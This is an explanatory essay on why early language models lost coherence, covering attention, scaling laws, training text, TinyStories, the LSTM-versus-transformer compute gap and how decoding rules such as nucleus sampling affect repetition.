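A neural cache adds direct lookup to a network that otherwise works from a summary. The transformer uses lookup, called attention, as its main mechanism. It computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token in the context so far. For each comparison, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

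Suppose the current token is "she", and the scores are 4 for "Maria", 1 for "brother" and 1 for "station", with all other tokens ignored. Raising e (about 2.718) to each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7. Dividing each result by their total gives weights of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so what the transformer adds to "she" comes almost entirely from "Maria".

The gradient can go from "she" to "Maria" in a single step instead of passing through every token in between, so it doesn't have to fade with distance. Transformers also add position information to each token, so the order of words in a distant sentence remains available. But the network still has to learn queries and keys that pick out the right tokens.

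Attention is also what makes long contexts expensive. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study by OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, estimate the number of operations per token as

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and positions, and width is the length of the list for each token. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens. That makes the first part about 2.9 billion operations and the second about 0.16 billion, so the part that depends on context added only about 5%. With a context of 19,200 tokens, the two parts would be equal. An LSTM, by contrast, does the same amount of work for each token however long the text is.

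Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web pages, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. They measured the loss separately at each position in the context. LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning as well as transformers did, but their loss stopped improving early in the context, while the transformers' loss kept falling smoothly as the amount of preceding text increased.

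This is good evidence that the two designs differed in how they used distant text. If the LSTMs had been worse at predicting English in general, they should have been behind from the first few tokens. A lack of training text probably didn't cause the plateau either, since the web collection had about 23 billion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as many as the Wikipedia collection at Stanford. But the comparison only measures prediction, so it doesn't show how coherent the LSTMs' own writing would have been.

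Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers learned short-range patterns first and longer-range ones only later in training, much as Karpathy's network learned to spell before it could sustain a theme.

### Why short memory is not the whole cause

Sentences in the Stanford collections average 21 to 24 tokens, so 200 tokens is eight or nine sentences, or about a paragraph. Word order mattered most within the last 20 tokens, about one sentence, and stopped mattering after 50. If short memory were the only problem, an LSTM should therefore have written individual sentences that made sense, lost track of who did what after two or three, and stayed on topic for most of a paragraph.

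The trigram samples roughly match such a prediction, since the model had two words of context and its text made sense for a few words. The recurrent networks did much worse than their memory would suggest. In the Graves LSTM's fragment about markets and "a son of humor", the clashing words are only a few words apart. The 2011 network wrote "the good boy for when to remove her bigger". Neither network needed a longer memory to avoid these mistakes.

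The comparison is imperfect because the Stanford measurements come from models that read whole words, while the two samples come from networks that read characters and may have used fewer words of context. But Graves's network reproduced the layout of articles over thousands of characters, so it retained at least some information for far longer than a sentence. Sutskever and colleagues trained their network with a method they regarded as a principled solution to the vanishing gradient problem, yet most of its sentences didn't make sense.

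A short memory can also be enough for a longer text than one might expect, because a text keeps repeating its subject. GPT-2's unicorn story mentions Dr Pérez so often that a model that could use only the last 200 tokens would usually still have his name. It would be more likely to lose facts that the story mentions only once.

GPT-2 made mistakes of that sort even when it had the relevant text. The "lost race of people" was still in its context when it wrote "a lost alien race", and "four-horned" is almost next to "unicorns". Attention made the earlier words available, but the model also had to learn how those words limit what can come next. A model can have "only child" in its context and still give Dr Okafor a sister if it has not learned what an only child is. Tests such as LAMBADA measure both access to the earlier text and the ability to use it, without separating the two. LAMBADA asks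 for the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage.

Kaplan and colleagues' results better separate the effects of model size and context length, because they compared transformers of many sizes with the same 1,024-token context. Larger models predicted better at every position except the first. The improvement on early tokens can't have come from a longer memory, because hardly any text preceded them. Larger models also improved faster over the first tokens, which suggested to Kaplan and colleagues that these models could detect patterns from less context.

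## Model size, training data and architecture

A longer memory was not the only thing that improved between 2011 and 2019. Models also gained parameters and learned from more text, and both of these raise the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a transformer needs about two operations per parameter to predict a token and about four more to calculate the gradient. This gives

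training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The same rule works roughly for a recurrent network. Training the 2011 network on one pass through its text took about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations (6 × 4.9 million parameters × 100 million characters). For the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and about 9 billion tokens of text, one pass took about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 27,000 times as many. Researchers switched from recurrent networks to transformers during the same years, so it is easy to mistake gains from scale for gains from the new design, or vice versa.

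### What a small model learns first

A language model's parameters have to encode spelling, word order, the meanings of words, facts about the world and ways of connecting a sentence to earlier ones. A small model can't hold all of this, and training favours the patterns that reduce the average loss most. A pattern reduces the average loss by the number of bits it saves when it applies, multiplied by how often it applies.

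Suppose, using invented numbers, that learning which words tend to follow "of the" saves a model 1 bit each time it applies, which is once every 100 tokens. This reduces the loss by 0.01 bits per token. Learning that an only child has no sister might save 6 bits each time, but if it applies only once in ten million tokens, it reduces the loss by 0.0000006 bits per token, about 17,000 times less. The first pattern also appears in the training data every few sentences and the second almost never, so the model has far fewer examples of the second to learn from. Patterns that connect distant tokens are harder still, because the model must learn to find the one earlier token that matters among hundreds that don't.

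*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) describes a popular theory that builds on this idea to explain why models improve so steadily with size. In this theory, a model learns the most useful patterns first. If the nth pattern reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/n^1.1, the loss that remains after n patterns is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.1. A model that can learn ten times as many patterns therefore removes about 21% of that remaining loss. Each further tenfold increase brings the same percentage gain, but from rarer patterns. The facts that keep a particular story consistent would be among the rare ones.

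The theory may be incomplete. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences much like Shannon's word pairs, but with about 8,000 made-up "words", none much more common than the rest. The loss still fell along the same kind of curve, even without a ranking from frequent to rare. The order of learning has more direct support. Karpathy's network learned to spell before it could sustain a theme, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks in general tend to learn simple patterns before finer ones.

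### The scaling law for model size

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as model size, data or training compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages and found that, when there was enough text and training went on for long enough, the loss was close to

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N again leaves out the parameters for the vocabulary and positions, and L is calculated with natural logarithms. For a model with 150 million parameters, the fraction in brackets is about 587,000, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.74, or a perplexity of 15.5. With 1.5 billion parameters, as in the largest GPT-2, the loss is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10. Each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Doubling the size reduces it by only 5%. By this formula,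 a transformer with as few parameters as the 2011 network would have a perplexity of about 35, however much web text it was trained on.

The 16% figure understates the gain from using ten times the parameters, because the formula implies that a large enough model would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible, since nobody can predict every word a writer will choose, but their models showed no sign of approaching a floor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) collects later estimates of the floor for web text, most of them between about 1.7 and 2.0. If the floor is 1.7, going from 150 million to 1.5 billion parameters cuts the avoidable part of the loss from 1.04 to 0.60, a reduction of more than 40%. If it is 2.0, the reduction is nearly 60%. Leaving out the floor can make the exponent less than half of what it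 should be, according to Barkeshli and colleagues, so the formula is better as a summary of the models tested than as a forecast for much larger ones.

The loss depended very little on a transformer's shape. Kaplan and colleagues built a model with 6 very wide layers whose loss was within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers, as in GPT-2. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several of the main scaling results for language using transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. The loss can therefore fall a long way without the model using distant text. The loss curve also doesn't show whether coherence improves as gradually as the loss does.

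### From newspaper sentences to web pages

Before 2019, researchers often trained language models on text that was unsuitable for teaching them to write. For years the standard collection was the Penn Treebank, the 0.9 million tokens of *Wall Street Journal* articles that the Stanford group used to test LSTMs, about the length of ten novels. The usual version had no capital letters and almost no punctuation. A placeholder replaced every word outside the 10,000 most common, and the letter N replaced numbers. Even a model that learned this text perfectly would have written news with placeholders instead of most names.

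In 2013, researchers at Google released a much larger collection, the One Billion Word Benchmark, which contained about 0.8 billion words of news with the sentences in random order. A model could learn a great deal from it about individual sentences but nothing about how one sentence follows from another, because adjacent sentences were unrelated. A pronoun at the start of a sentence, for example, had no antecedent in the sentence before. The best possible model of this collection would change the subject after every sentence, and a model that stayed on topic would have a higher loss. Researchers trained some of the strongest language models of the period on this collection.

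WikiText-103, released in 2016, preserved the connections between sentences by including complete articles. It has 103 million words from about 28,000 Wikipedia articles, or about 3,600 words per article, with the original capitals and punctuation. Because it contains only encyclopedia articles, a model could learn little from it about telling a story or arguing a case.

GPT-2 was trained on 40 GB of web pages, including news, fiction, instructions, reviews and arguments. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts OpenWebText, a public imitation of this collection, at about 9 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used an extended version of the original collection, with 20.3 million documents and 16.2 billion words. Its documents average about 800 words, or 1,100 tokens, so GPT-2's context of 1,024 tokens could cover most of a typical page.

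| Collection | Approximate size | Unit of connected text |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million tokens | newspaper article |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 0.8 billion words | single sentence |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million words | encyclopedia article |
| GPT-2's web pages | 9 billion tokens | web page |

More text and larger models helped each other. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a second formula for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens:

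L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The first term inside the brackets shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the text grows, so the larger of the two limits the result. The formula gives these losses for a small and a large model:

| | 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million parameters | 3.61 | 3.20 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.48 | 2.37 |

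A hundredfold increase in parameters reduces the loss by less than 4% when the training text is about the size of WikiText-103, and by 26% when there is about as much text as GPT-2 had. These figures come from a fit to web pages and wouldn't transfer exactly to Wikipedia, but the difference is large enough to suggest why nobody built a model of GPT-2's size earlier. Researchers who measured progress on the older collections would have seen little benefit from a model that large.

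The choice of text mattered as well as the amount. Patel and Han paired seven model designs published between 2019 and 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years, and trained small models on each combination. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, using the newest text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while using the newest design helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The models were scored on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, which didn't measure coherence. The oldest design was GPT-2, so the study also doesn't show the effect of switching from LSTMs to transformers.

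One of the collections, the Pile, did worse than OpenWebText even though it was larger and newer. It mixes 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, computer code and legal opinions, and Patel and Han suspect that little of this material helps with tests in ordinary English. They also argue that a small model has so little capacity that its trainers must choose its data carefully, while a large one can absorb almost anything.

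### Small models that write coherent stories

Small models might write badly because English is complicated, or because their training text covers too many subjects. A model trained on Wikipedia, for example, has to learn both English and a vast number of facts with the same parameters. To find out, Eldan and Li (2023) designed *TinyStories*, a collection of text that keeps the grammar, dialogue, and cause and effect of ordinary stories but leaves out nearly everything a child of three or four would not know.

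TinyStories started with a list of about 1,500 basic words. For each story, the researchers drew one verb, one noun and one adjective at random, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and often added a requirement such as a dialogue or a bad ending. They instructed GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two later OpenAI models, to write a short story that included the three words and otherwise used only language a three-year-old would probably understand. Without the random words, the two models produced very repetitive stories.

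Eldan and Li trained transformers with between about 1 million and 80 million parameters on the result. To test them, they wrote about 50 story openings, most of which break off in the middle of a sentence. Each model continued every opening ten times, and GPT-4 marked the continuations out of 10 as if a student had written them. Several versions of GPT-2 continued the same openings. The four small models in this table all have eight layers:

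| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The model with 8.3 million parameters writes stories several paragraphs long and scored two points higher for consistency than a GPT-2 more than 90 times its size. Grammar needed fewer parameters than consistency. Going from 1 million to 2.5 million parameters raised the grammar score by about one point and the consistency score by more than two and a half.

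In one of the openings, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder to the top of a wall, the ladder falls, and a park ranger notices that she is stuck and shouts to her. In the smallest model's continuation, Lucy offers to help and the two go off to have fun in the park. The continuation by the model with 8.3 million parameters still has Lucy up high, but the ranger helps her reach the top of the ladder. In the continuation by the model with 28 million parameters, Lucy explains that the ladder fell, and the ranger lifts her down.

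Another model had 21 million parameters but only one layer, so information could be passed from earlier tokens to later ones only once. It wrote "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy." The sentence is grammatical but loses track of who is being rescued, a kind of mistake common in older models. Eldan and Li concluded that keeping track of context depends mostly on the number of layers, while knowledge of facts depends more on the width of the layers.

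Depth affected the writing in ways that the loss didn't reflect. A wide model with one layer had a slightly lower loss than a narrow model with two layers (1.54 against 1.60). Eldan and Li trained models of these two shapes to write stories from instructions, such as a given plot or a required sentence. GPT-4 scored the one-layer model 5.81 for following the instructions and the two-layer model 7.23.

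The comparison is unfair to GPT-2. The openings resemble the stories the small models were trained on, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages. GPT-4 graded the output, and because it had helped write the training stories, its grades may be biased toward their style. GPT-2 would also do far better on almost any subject outside a small child's world. Eldan and Li compared the small models' output with the training stories and concluded that the models were not relying on memorization. They also trained a model on instructions that never combined a plot summary with a list of words, and it could still follow instructions that did.

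The number of parameters needed for coherence therefore depends on the training text. A few million are enough for stories about dogs, soup and snowmen, but hundreds of millions are not reliably enough for the whole web. The 2011 network had 4.9 million parameters, more than the second model in the table, but it had to cover all the subjects in Wikipedia. *TinyStories* doesn't show whether that network could have written coherent stories if it had been trained on simple ones, because Eldan and Li trained only transformers.

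Nobody could have run this experiment before 2020, because the models that generated the stories didn't exist. The transformer and the V100 chip had both existed since 2017, and each of the models with up to about 35 million parameters took at most 30 hours to train on that chip. People could have written the stories instead, but they would have needed a very large number of them in a tightly restricted vocabulary, and there was no reason to expect such a strange project to succeed.

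### How much the transformer contributed

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute the transformer saved by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. For each design, they recorded the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a curve to the results. They then used the curves to compare how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the training budgets of 2017, the ratio was about 77. They also report two earlier estimates for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 60 times and 20 to 50 times.

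The advantage grows because the curves have different slopes. Ten times as much compute removed about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. Most changes to a model's design don't produce a growing advantage. Gundlach and colleagues also removed four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, and the slope hardly changed. Chen and colleagues have since found other designs whose advantage grows with scale, but those advantages are far smaller. At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, a standard transformer needs 1.55 times as much compute as their best design, a transformer that gains layers during training.

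The figure of 77 is uncertain. The transformers in the experiment had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. The researchers compared the two designs at losses of 5.3 and 4.4 (perplexities of 200 and 81), where neither was close to writing coherent paragraphs on general subjects. Small errors in the slopes also become large errors over a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the innovations they studied, including the transformer, had made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. Changing the gap between the two slopes by a quarter moved that estimate to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860.

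The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. It had a single layer, and although two-layer versions did worse at these sizes, that might not hold for much larger models. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on training large LSTMs. On the other hand, the training sequences were only 128 tokens long. The transformer's advantage lies mainly in using more distant text, so longer sequences would probably have widened the gap.

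Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, growth in compute would make up for a 77-fold saving in about three years and a 20-fold saving in a little over two. If the LSTM's curve had continued, LSTMs might have reached the same losses two or three years later than transformers did.

In practice the delay would probably have been longer. During training, an LSTM has to finish one token before it can start on the next, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at the same time. Graphics chips are fast only when they have thousands of calculations to do at once. The operation count doesn't include this difference, so an LSTM that needed 77 times as many operations could have taken far more than 77 times as long to train.

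### Whether coherent text could have come earlier

Recurrent networks eventually wrote coherent text. RWKV, a recurrent design from 2023, has versions with up to 14 billion parameters. In 2024 a group including LSTM co-inventor Hochreiter introduced a redesign called xLSTM, and later trained a 7-billion-parameter version. Both designs still summarize the preceding text in a state of fixed size, though a far larger one than the 1,500 numbers of the 2011 network. So coherent writing doesn't strictly require attention to every earlier token.

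These networks are weak evidence about what an LSTM could have done in 2015. Their designers simplified how the state changes so that a chip can process many tokens at once during training, which removes the LSTM's main practical handicap. The designers also had web-scale text and several years of experience with large transformers. Gundlach and colleagues left xLSTM out of their comparison because they wanted a baseline from before the transformer.

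The falling cost of matching GPT-2 is another clue. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which would have cost about $43,000. In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot from scratch. Willison (2025) reports in the post *nanochat* that four hours on eight rented H100 chips, at a cost of about $100, produced a model whose conversation was "almost coherent", and that twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2 in 3.04 hours for about $73, a 600-fold reduction in cost (Willison, 2026). These comparisons with GPT-2 are based on average scores across 22 tests, many of them multiple choice, and don't directly compare the models' writing.

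Part of the saving comes from better chips. The 2019 run used 5,376 chip-hours and the 2026 run used about 24, some 220 times fewer. An H100's rated speed is roughly eight times that of the TPU used in 2019, which leaves a factor of very roughly 25 for better methods and better training text. With the knowledge of 2026, OpenAI might have trained a model as good as GPT-2 for around $2,000 in 2019. For the original $43,000, it could have used chips that did one twenty-fifth as much computation per dollar, which suggests that computers from several years earlier would have been good enough.

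The knowledge and the text were harder to get. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to better algorithms, and that much of the measured gain came from a few changes that matter more at larger scales. Changes of this kind are hard to discover with little compute. At the smallest amounts of compute Gundlach and colleagues tested, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about a tenth of what they estimate for 2017. Better data also depended on earlier experiments. Some of the best recent collections rely on programs trained to predict which pages will improve a model, and researchers could build those programs only after training many models and seeing which text helped.

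## How the next word was chosen

Better designs, more parameters and more text all improved a model's probabilities. But the text that people read also depends on the decoding rule, and a bad rule can make a good model write nonsense. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the opening of OpenAI's unicorn story to the second-largest GPT-2, which has about 770 million parameters, and changed only the decoding rule. With one rule, the continuation reached the name of a Mexican university and then repeated it over and over. Another rule produced a story in which the unicorns became Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge."

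### Six decoding rules

Suppose the text so far is "Anna poured the tea into a", and a model assigns probabilities to only six possible next words. (A real model does this for tens of thousands of tokens.) The first row of the table gives the model's probabilities, and the other rows show how often each word would appear under other rules for choosing a word.

| Rule | cup | mug | glass | bowl | thermos | violin |
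|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 50% | 25% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 74.6% | 18.7% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 57.5% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 26.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0 | 0 |

Full sampling draws each word in proportion to its probability, so Anna pours her tea into a violin once in 100 draws. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word.

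Temperature, t, changes the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At t = 0.5 it squares them, which, before rescaling, takes "cup" from 0.5 to 0.25 but "violin" from 0.01 to 0.0001. Temperatures below 1 therefore favour the words that were already likely, while temperatures above 1 shift probability towards the unlikely ones.

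Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, the top three words add up to 0.87, which is less than p, so the group also includes "bowl".

Nucleus sampling has the advantage that the group can grow and shrink. Hundreds of words would be reasonable after "My favourite animal is the", and a k of 3 excludes nearly all of them. Only one word is likely after "the United States of", so a k of 3 also lets in two bad ones. Holtzman and colleagues found that the nucleus usually contained between one and a thousand tokens.

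Beam search looks for a probable text instead of a probable next word. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and again keeps only the most probable. With two partial texts, it would keep "cup" (probability 0.5) and "mug" (0.25). Suppose the most likely word after "cup" has a probability of 0.3 and the most likely word after "mug" has a probability of 0.8. The two-word totals are then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so the text with "mug" now ranks first, whereas greedy decoding would already have discarded it.

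### Why the most probable text repeats itself

The most probable text is usually nothing like what people write. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of each toss, yet a real sequence has about 60. Ordinary writing also regularly includes less likely words. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

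Probable text tends to loop because a phrase becomes easier to predict once it has occurred. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated, and that this was true of the vast majority of the phrases they tried, even random ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so after a few repetitions it keeps repeating the same phrase.

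GPT-2 gave greedy text an average penalty of about 0.6 bits per token and human text 3.6, so beam search ranks a loop above almost anything a person would write. Searching more thoroughly doesn't help. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts, the top-ranked result for the two largest versions of GPT-2 was to stop immediately after the unicorn opening, because every further word can only lower the total probability.

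### Why full sampling goes astray

Full sampling avoids most loops but sometimes draws an absurd word. Each absurd word has a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them. If their combined probability is 1% at each step, the chance of drawing at least one in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. After "Anna poured the tea into a violin", words about strings and orchestras become more likely, and the tea may never come up again.

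Holtzman and colleagues found that text sampled from GPT-2's full distribution was less predictable than human text, with a perplexity of 22.7 compared with 12.4. If GPT-2's probabilities had been exactly right, the two would have been equally predictable on average, so GPT-2 was giving unlikely words too much probability overall.

*MIXCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that standard training does little to discourage this. If nobody writes "violin" in the tea sentence, sharing its 1% among the other words would reduce the loss by only about 0.015 bits. Giving almost no probability to a word that does occur raises the loss far more, so a model does better in training by spreading probability across many words. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 further with an objective that penalizes unlikely text more strongly. When words were sampled from the full distribution, people preferred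 this model's text to that of a GPT-2 given standard further training. But with a carefully tuned nucleus, the two models wrote about equally well.

Cutting off the least likely words also has a mathematical justification. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that probabilities add up to 1, so a model can overrate some words only by underrating others. If a model always gives every word at least 95% of its true probability, it cannot overrate any word by more than 0.05. Any word it gives a probability above 0.05 must therefore be a possible continuation. In the tea example, this guarantees the first four words. "Thermos" and "violin" fall below the cutoff, so the rule removes both, even though "thermos" is a sensible continuation.

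### GPT-2 compared with human text

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages that were not in its training text, and collected 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens for each decoding rule. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Rule | Perplexity | Stuck in a loop | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.28% | – |
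| Greedy | 1.5 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.94% | – |
| Full sampling | 22.7 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nearly three quarters of the passages produced by greedy decoding got stuck in a loop, compared with about one in 280 for nucleus sampling. Beam search looks better than greedy decoding partly because wider searches tend to produce shorter texts, which have less room for a loop.

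For each rule, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages was. A program then classified passages as GPT-2's or human using only these ratings and GPT-2's probabilities, and the combined score is higher when the program made more errors. Because a lack of variety also lowers the score, the 0.19 for top-k sampling with k = 40 doesn't mean that readers disliked those passages. The scores for top-k and nucleus sampling are also for modified versions of those rules. Both rules normally give most words a probability of zero, which would have pushed their scores close to zero, so the researchers mixed in 10% of the full distribution.

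### Training against repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that better decoding only hides a fault in the model's probabilities. They trained a 16-layer transformer on WikiText-103 and recorded its top guess for each next word in real articles. The guess repeated one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the real next word. The context was human text, so the extra repetition could not have come from loops in the model's own output.

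Part of this gap would exist even if the probabilities were perfect. A program that always guesses "cup" in the tea sentence will overuse the word, even though 50% is the correct probability for "cup". The two percentages therefore show that top guesses are repetitive, which explains why greedy decoding works poorly, but they are weaker evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

Welleck and colleagues blamed the training objective for two reasons. It rewards good probabilities across the whole vocabulary without paying special attention to which word comes first, and it never makes the model write more than one word. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to certain wrong words:

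penalty = −log(1 − probability of the wrong word)

The wrong words are those that have already appeared in the text, except the word that actually comes next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty for a wrong word is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.015 bits if the probability was 0.01. In a second stage, the model writes 100-word continuations and is penalized for every word in a repeated sequence. This stage took only 1,500 parameter updates.

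The share of four-word sequences that were repeats fell from 52% to 1.3% with beam search, close to the 0.6% in human text, and from 44% to 5.8% with greedy decoding. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7, so two models with almost the same perplexity can produce very different text. The second stage alone reduced repetition in a version of GPT-2 from 51% to 4%.

Crowdworkers preferred the retrained model to the original in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. A fairer test is against the original model with nucleus sampling, and crowdworkers preferred the retrained model in 59% of those comparisons, a margin that was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers preferred the retrained model 83% of the time. So retraining improved the text, but for ordinary readers a better decoding rule helped nearly as much.

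### Whether models stumble over their own mistakes

During training, a language model predicts each word from earlier words that people wrote. When it generates text, most of the earlier words are its own. The exposure-bias hypothesis is that this difference makes mistakes accumulate, because a strange word gives the model a context unlike any in its training text, which leads to another strange word.

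*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed mixing the model's own words into its training. At each step, the model receives at random either the real previous word or one it has generated, and its own words become more common as training goes on. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) questioned whether this was the right solution. One difficulty is that the target words stay the same when the context changes. If the real text is "into a cup and drank it" and the model substitutes "violin" for "cup", it is still trained to predict "and drank it".

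Researchers had proposed many such remedies before anyone carefully measured how serious the problem was. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having a transformer trained on WikiText-103 continue either real text or its own earlier output. If exposure bias were serious, the model should write much better after real text, and the difference should grow with the length of the context.

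The difference was small and did not clearly grow with longer contexts. Automatic scores were about 1% better after real text, and an LSTM gave similar results. People rated the quality of the transformer's continuations 3.74 out of 5 after 20 tokens of real text and 3.72 after 20 tokens of its own. After 60 tokens, the ratings were 3.61 and 3.59. Consistency with the context showed a wider gap, about 3%, but some of that was unavoidable because the model's own text was a worse context to be consistent with. The model could even recover when He and colleagues shuffled the words in the context.

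These tests could miss damage that builds up slowly, since the contexts in the human ratings had at most 80 tokens and each continuation had 20. They also measure only how much worse a model gets when it reads its own text. As He and colleagues point out, a model that ignored its context altogether would therefore pass easily, even though it would write gibberish.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion with longer texts. Arora and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 openings up to a total of 512 tokens, and used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for a human author. If a model makes an average error ε per token on human text, its total error over T tokens is Tε when mistakes don't accumulate and can reach T²ε when they do. They found that the total grew almost as fast as the square of the length.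 By their measure, accumulation added 61% to the error under greedy decoding, 70% under beam search and 39% under full sampling.

The two results are hard to compare directly because Arora and colleagues measured disagreement with another language model, not what readers noticed, and used texts several times longer. Both groups found some harm from exposure bias, and Arora and colleagues found most of it under the rules that cause loops. Exposure bias therefore plausibly helps explain loops, but it is probably not the main reason that older models lost their subject within a sentence.

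### Repetition in the training text

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler explanation, that people often repeat themselves for good reasons and models learn to do the same. The researchers sorted each of five text collections by how many word pairs were repeats, divided it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

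A second experiment is stronger evidence that repetition is the cause, because it used the full collections. During training, Li and colleagues often hid repeated phrases from the attention mechanism, so that the model had to predict later words without them. On WikiText-103, the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output fell from 47% to 10%, compared with 3.6% in human text. Hiding the same number of random words instead reduced the share only to 38%.

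However, perplexity rose from 22 to 28, which is a large loss. Repetition helps a model predict words related to a text's topic. For example, a story about Dr Pérez has to keep using that name. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences of such words from an ordinary GPT-2, it gave the later ones much lower probability, but the probability of repeated grammatical words hardly changed. The tendency to repeat words helps a model stay on topic, but it can also cause loops.

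Li and colleagues argue that unlikelihood training and several other remedies work mainly because they penalize repetition of this kind. But Zhang and colleagues noted the same year that researchers did not agree on what causes degeneration.

### What better decoding could repair

GPT-2 already had most of what it needed to write a coherent paragraph, but it also needed the right decoding rule. Changing from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling cut the share of passages that got stuck repeating themselves from 74% to 0.4%, with no change to the model's parameters. If OpenAI had used greedy decoding or beam search for its published samples instead of top-k sampling, GPT-2 might have looked much less impressive. Some of the apparent progress between 2015 and 2019 therefore came from better decoding.

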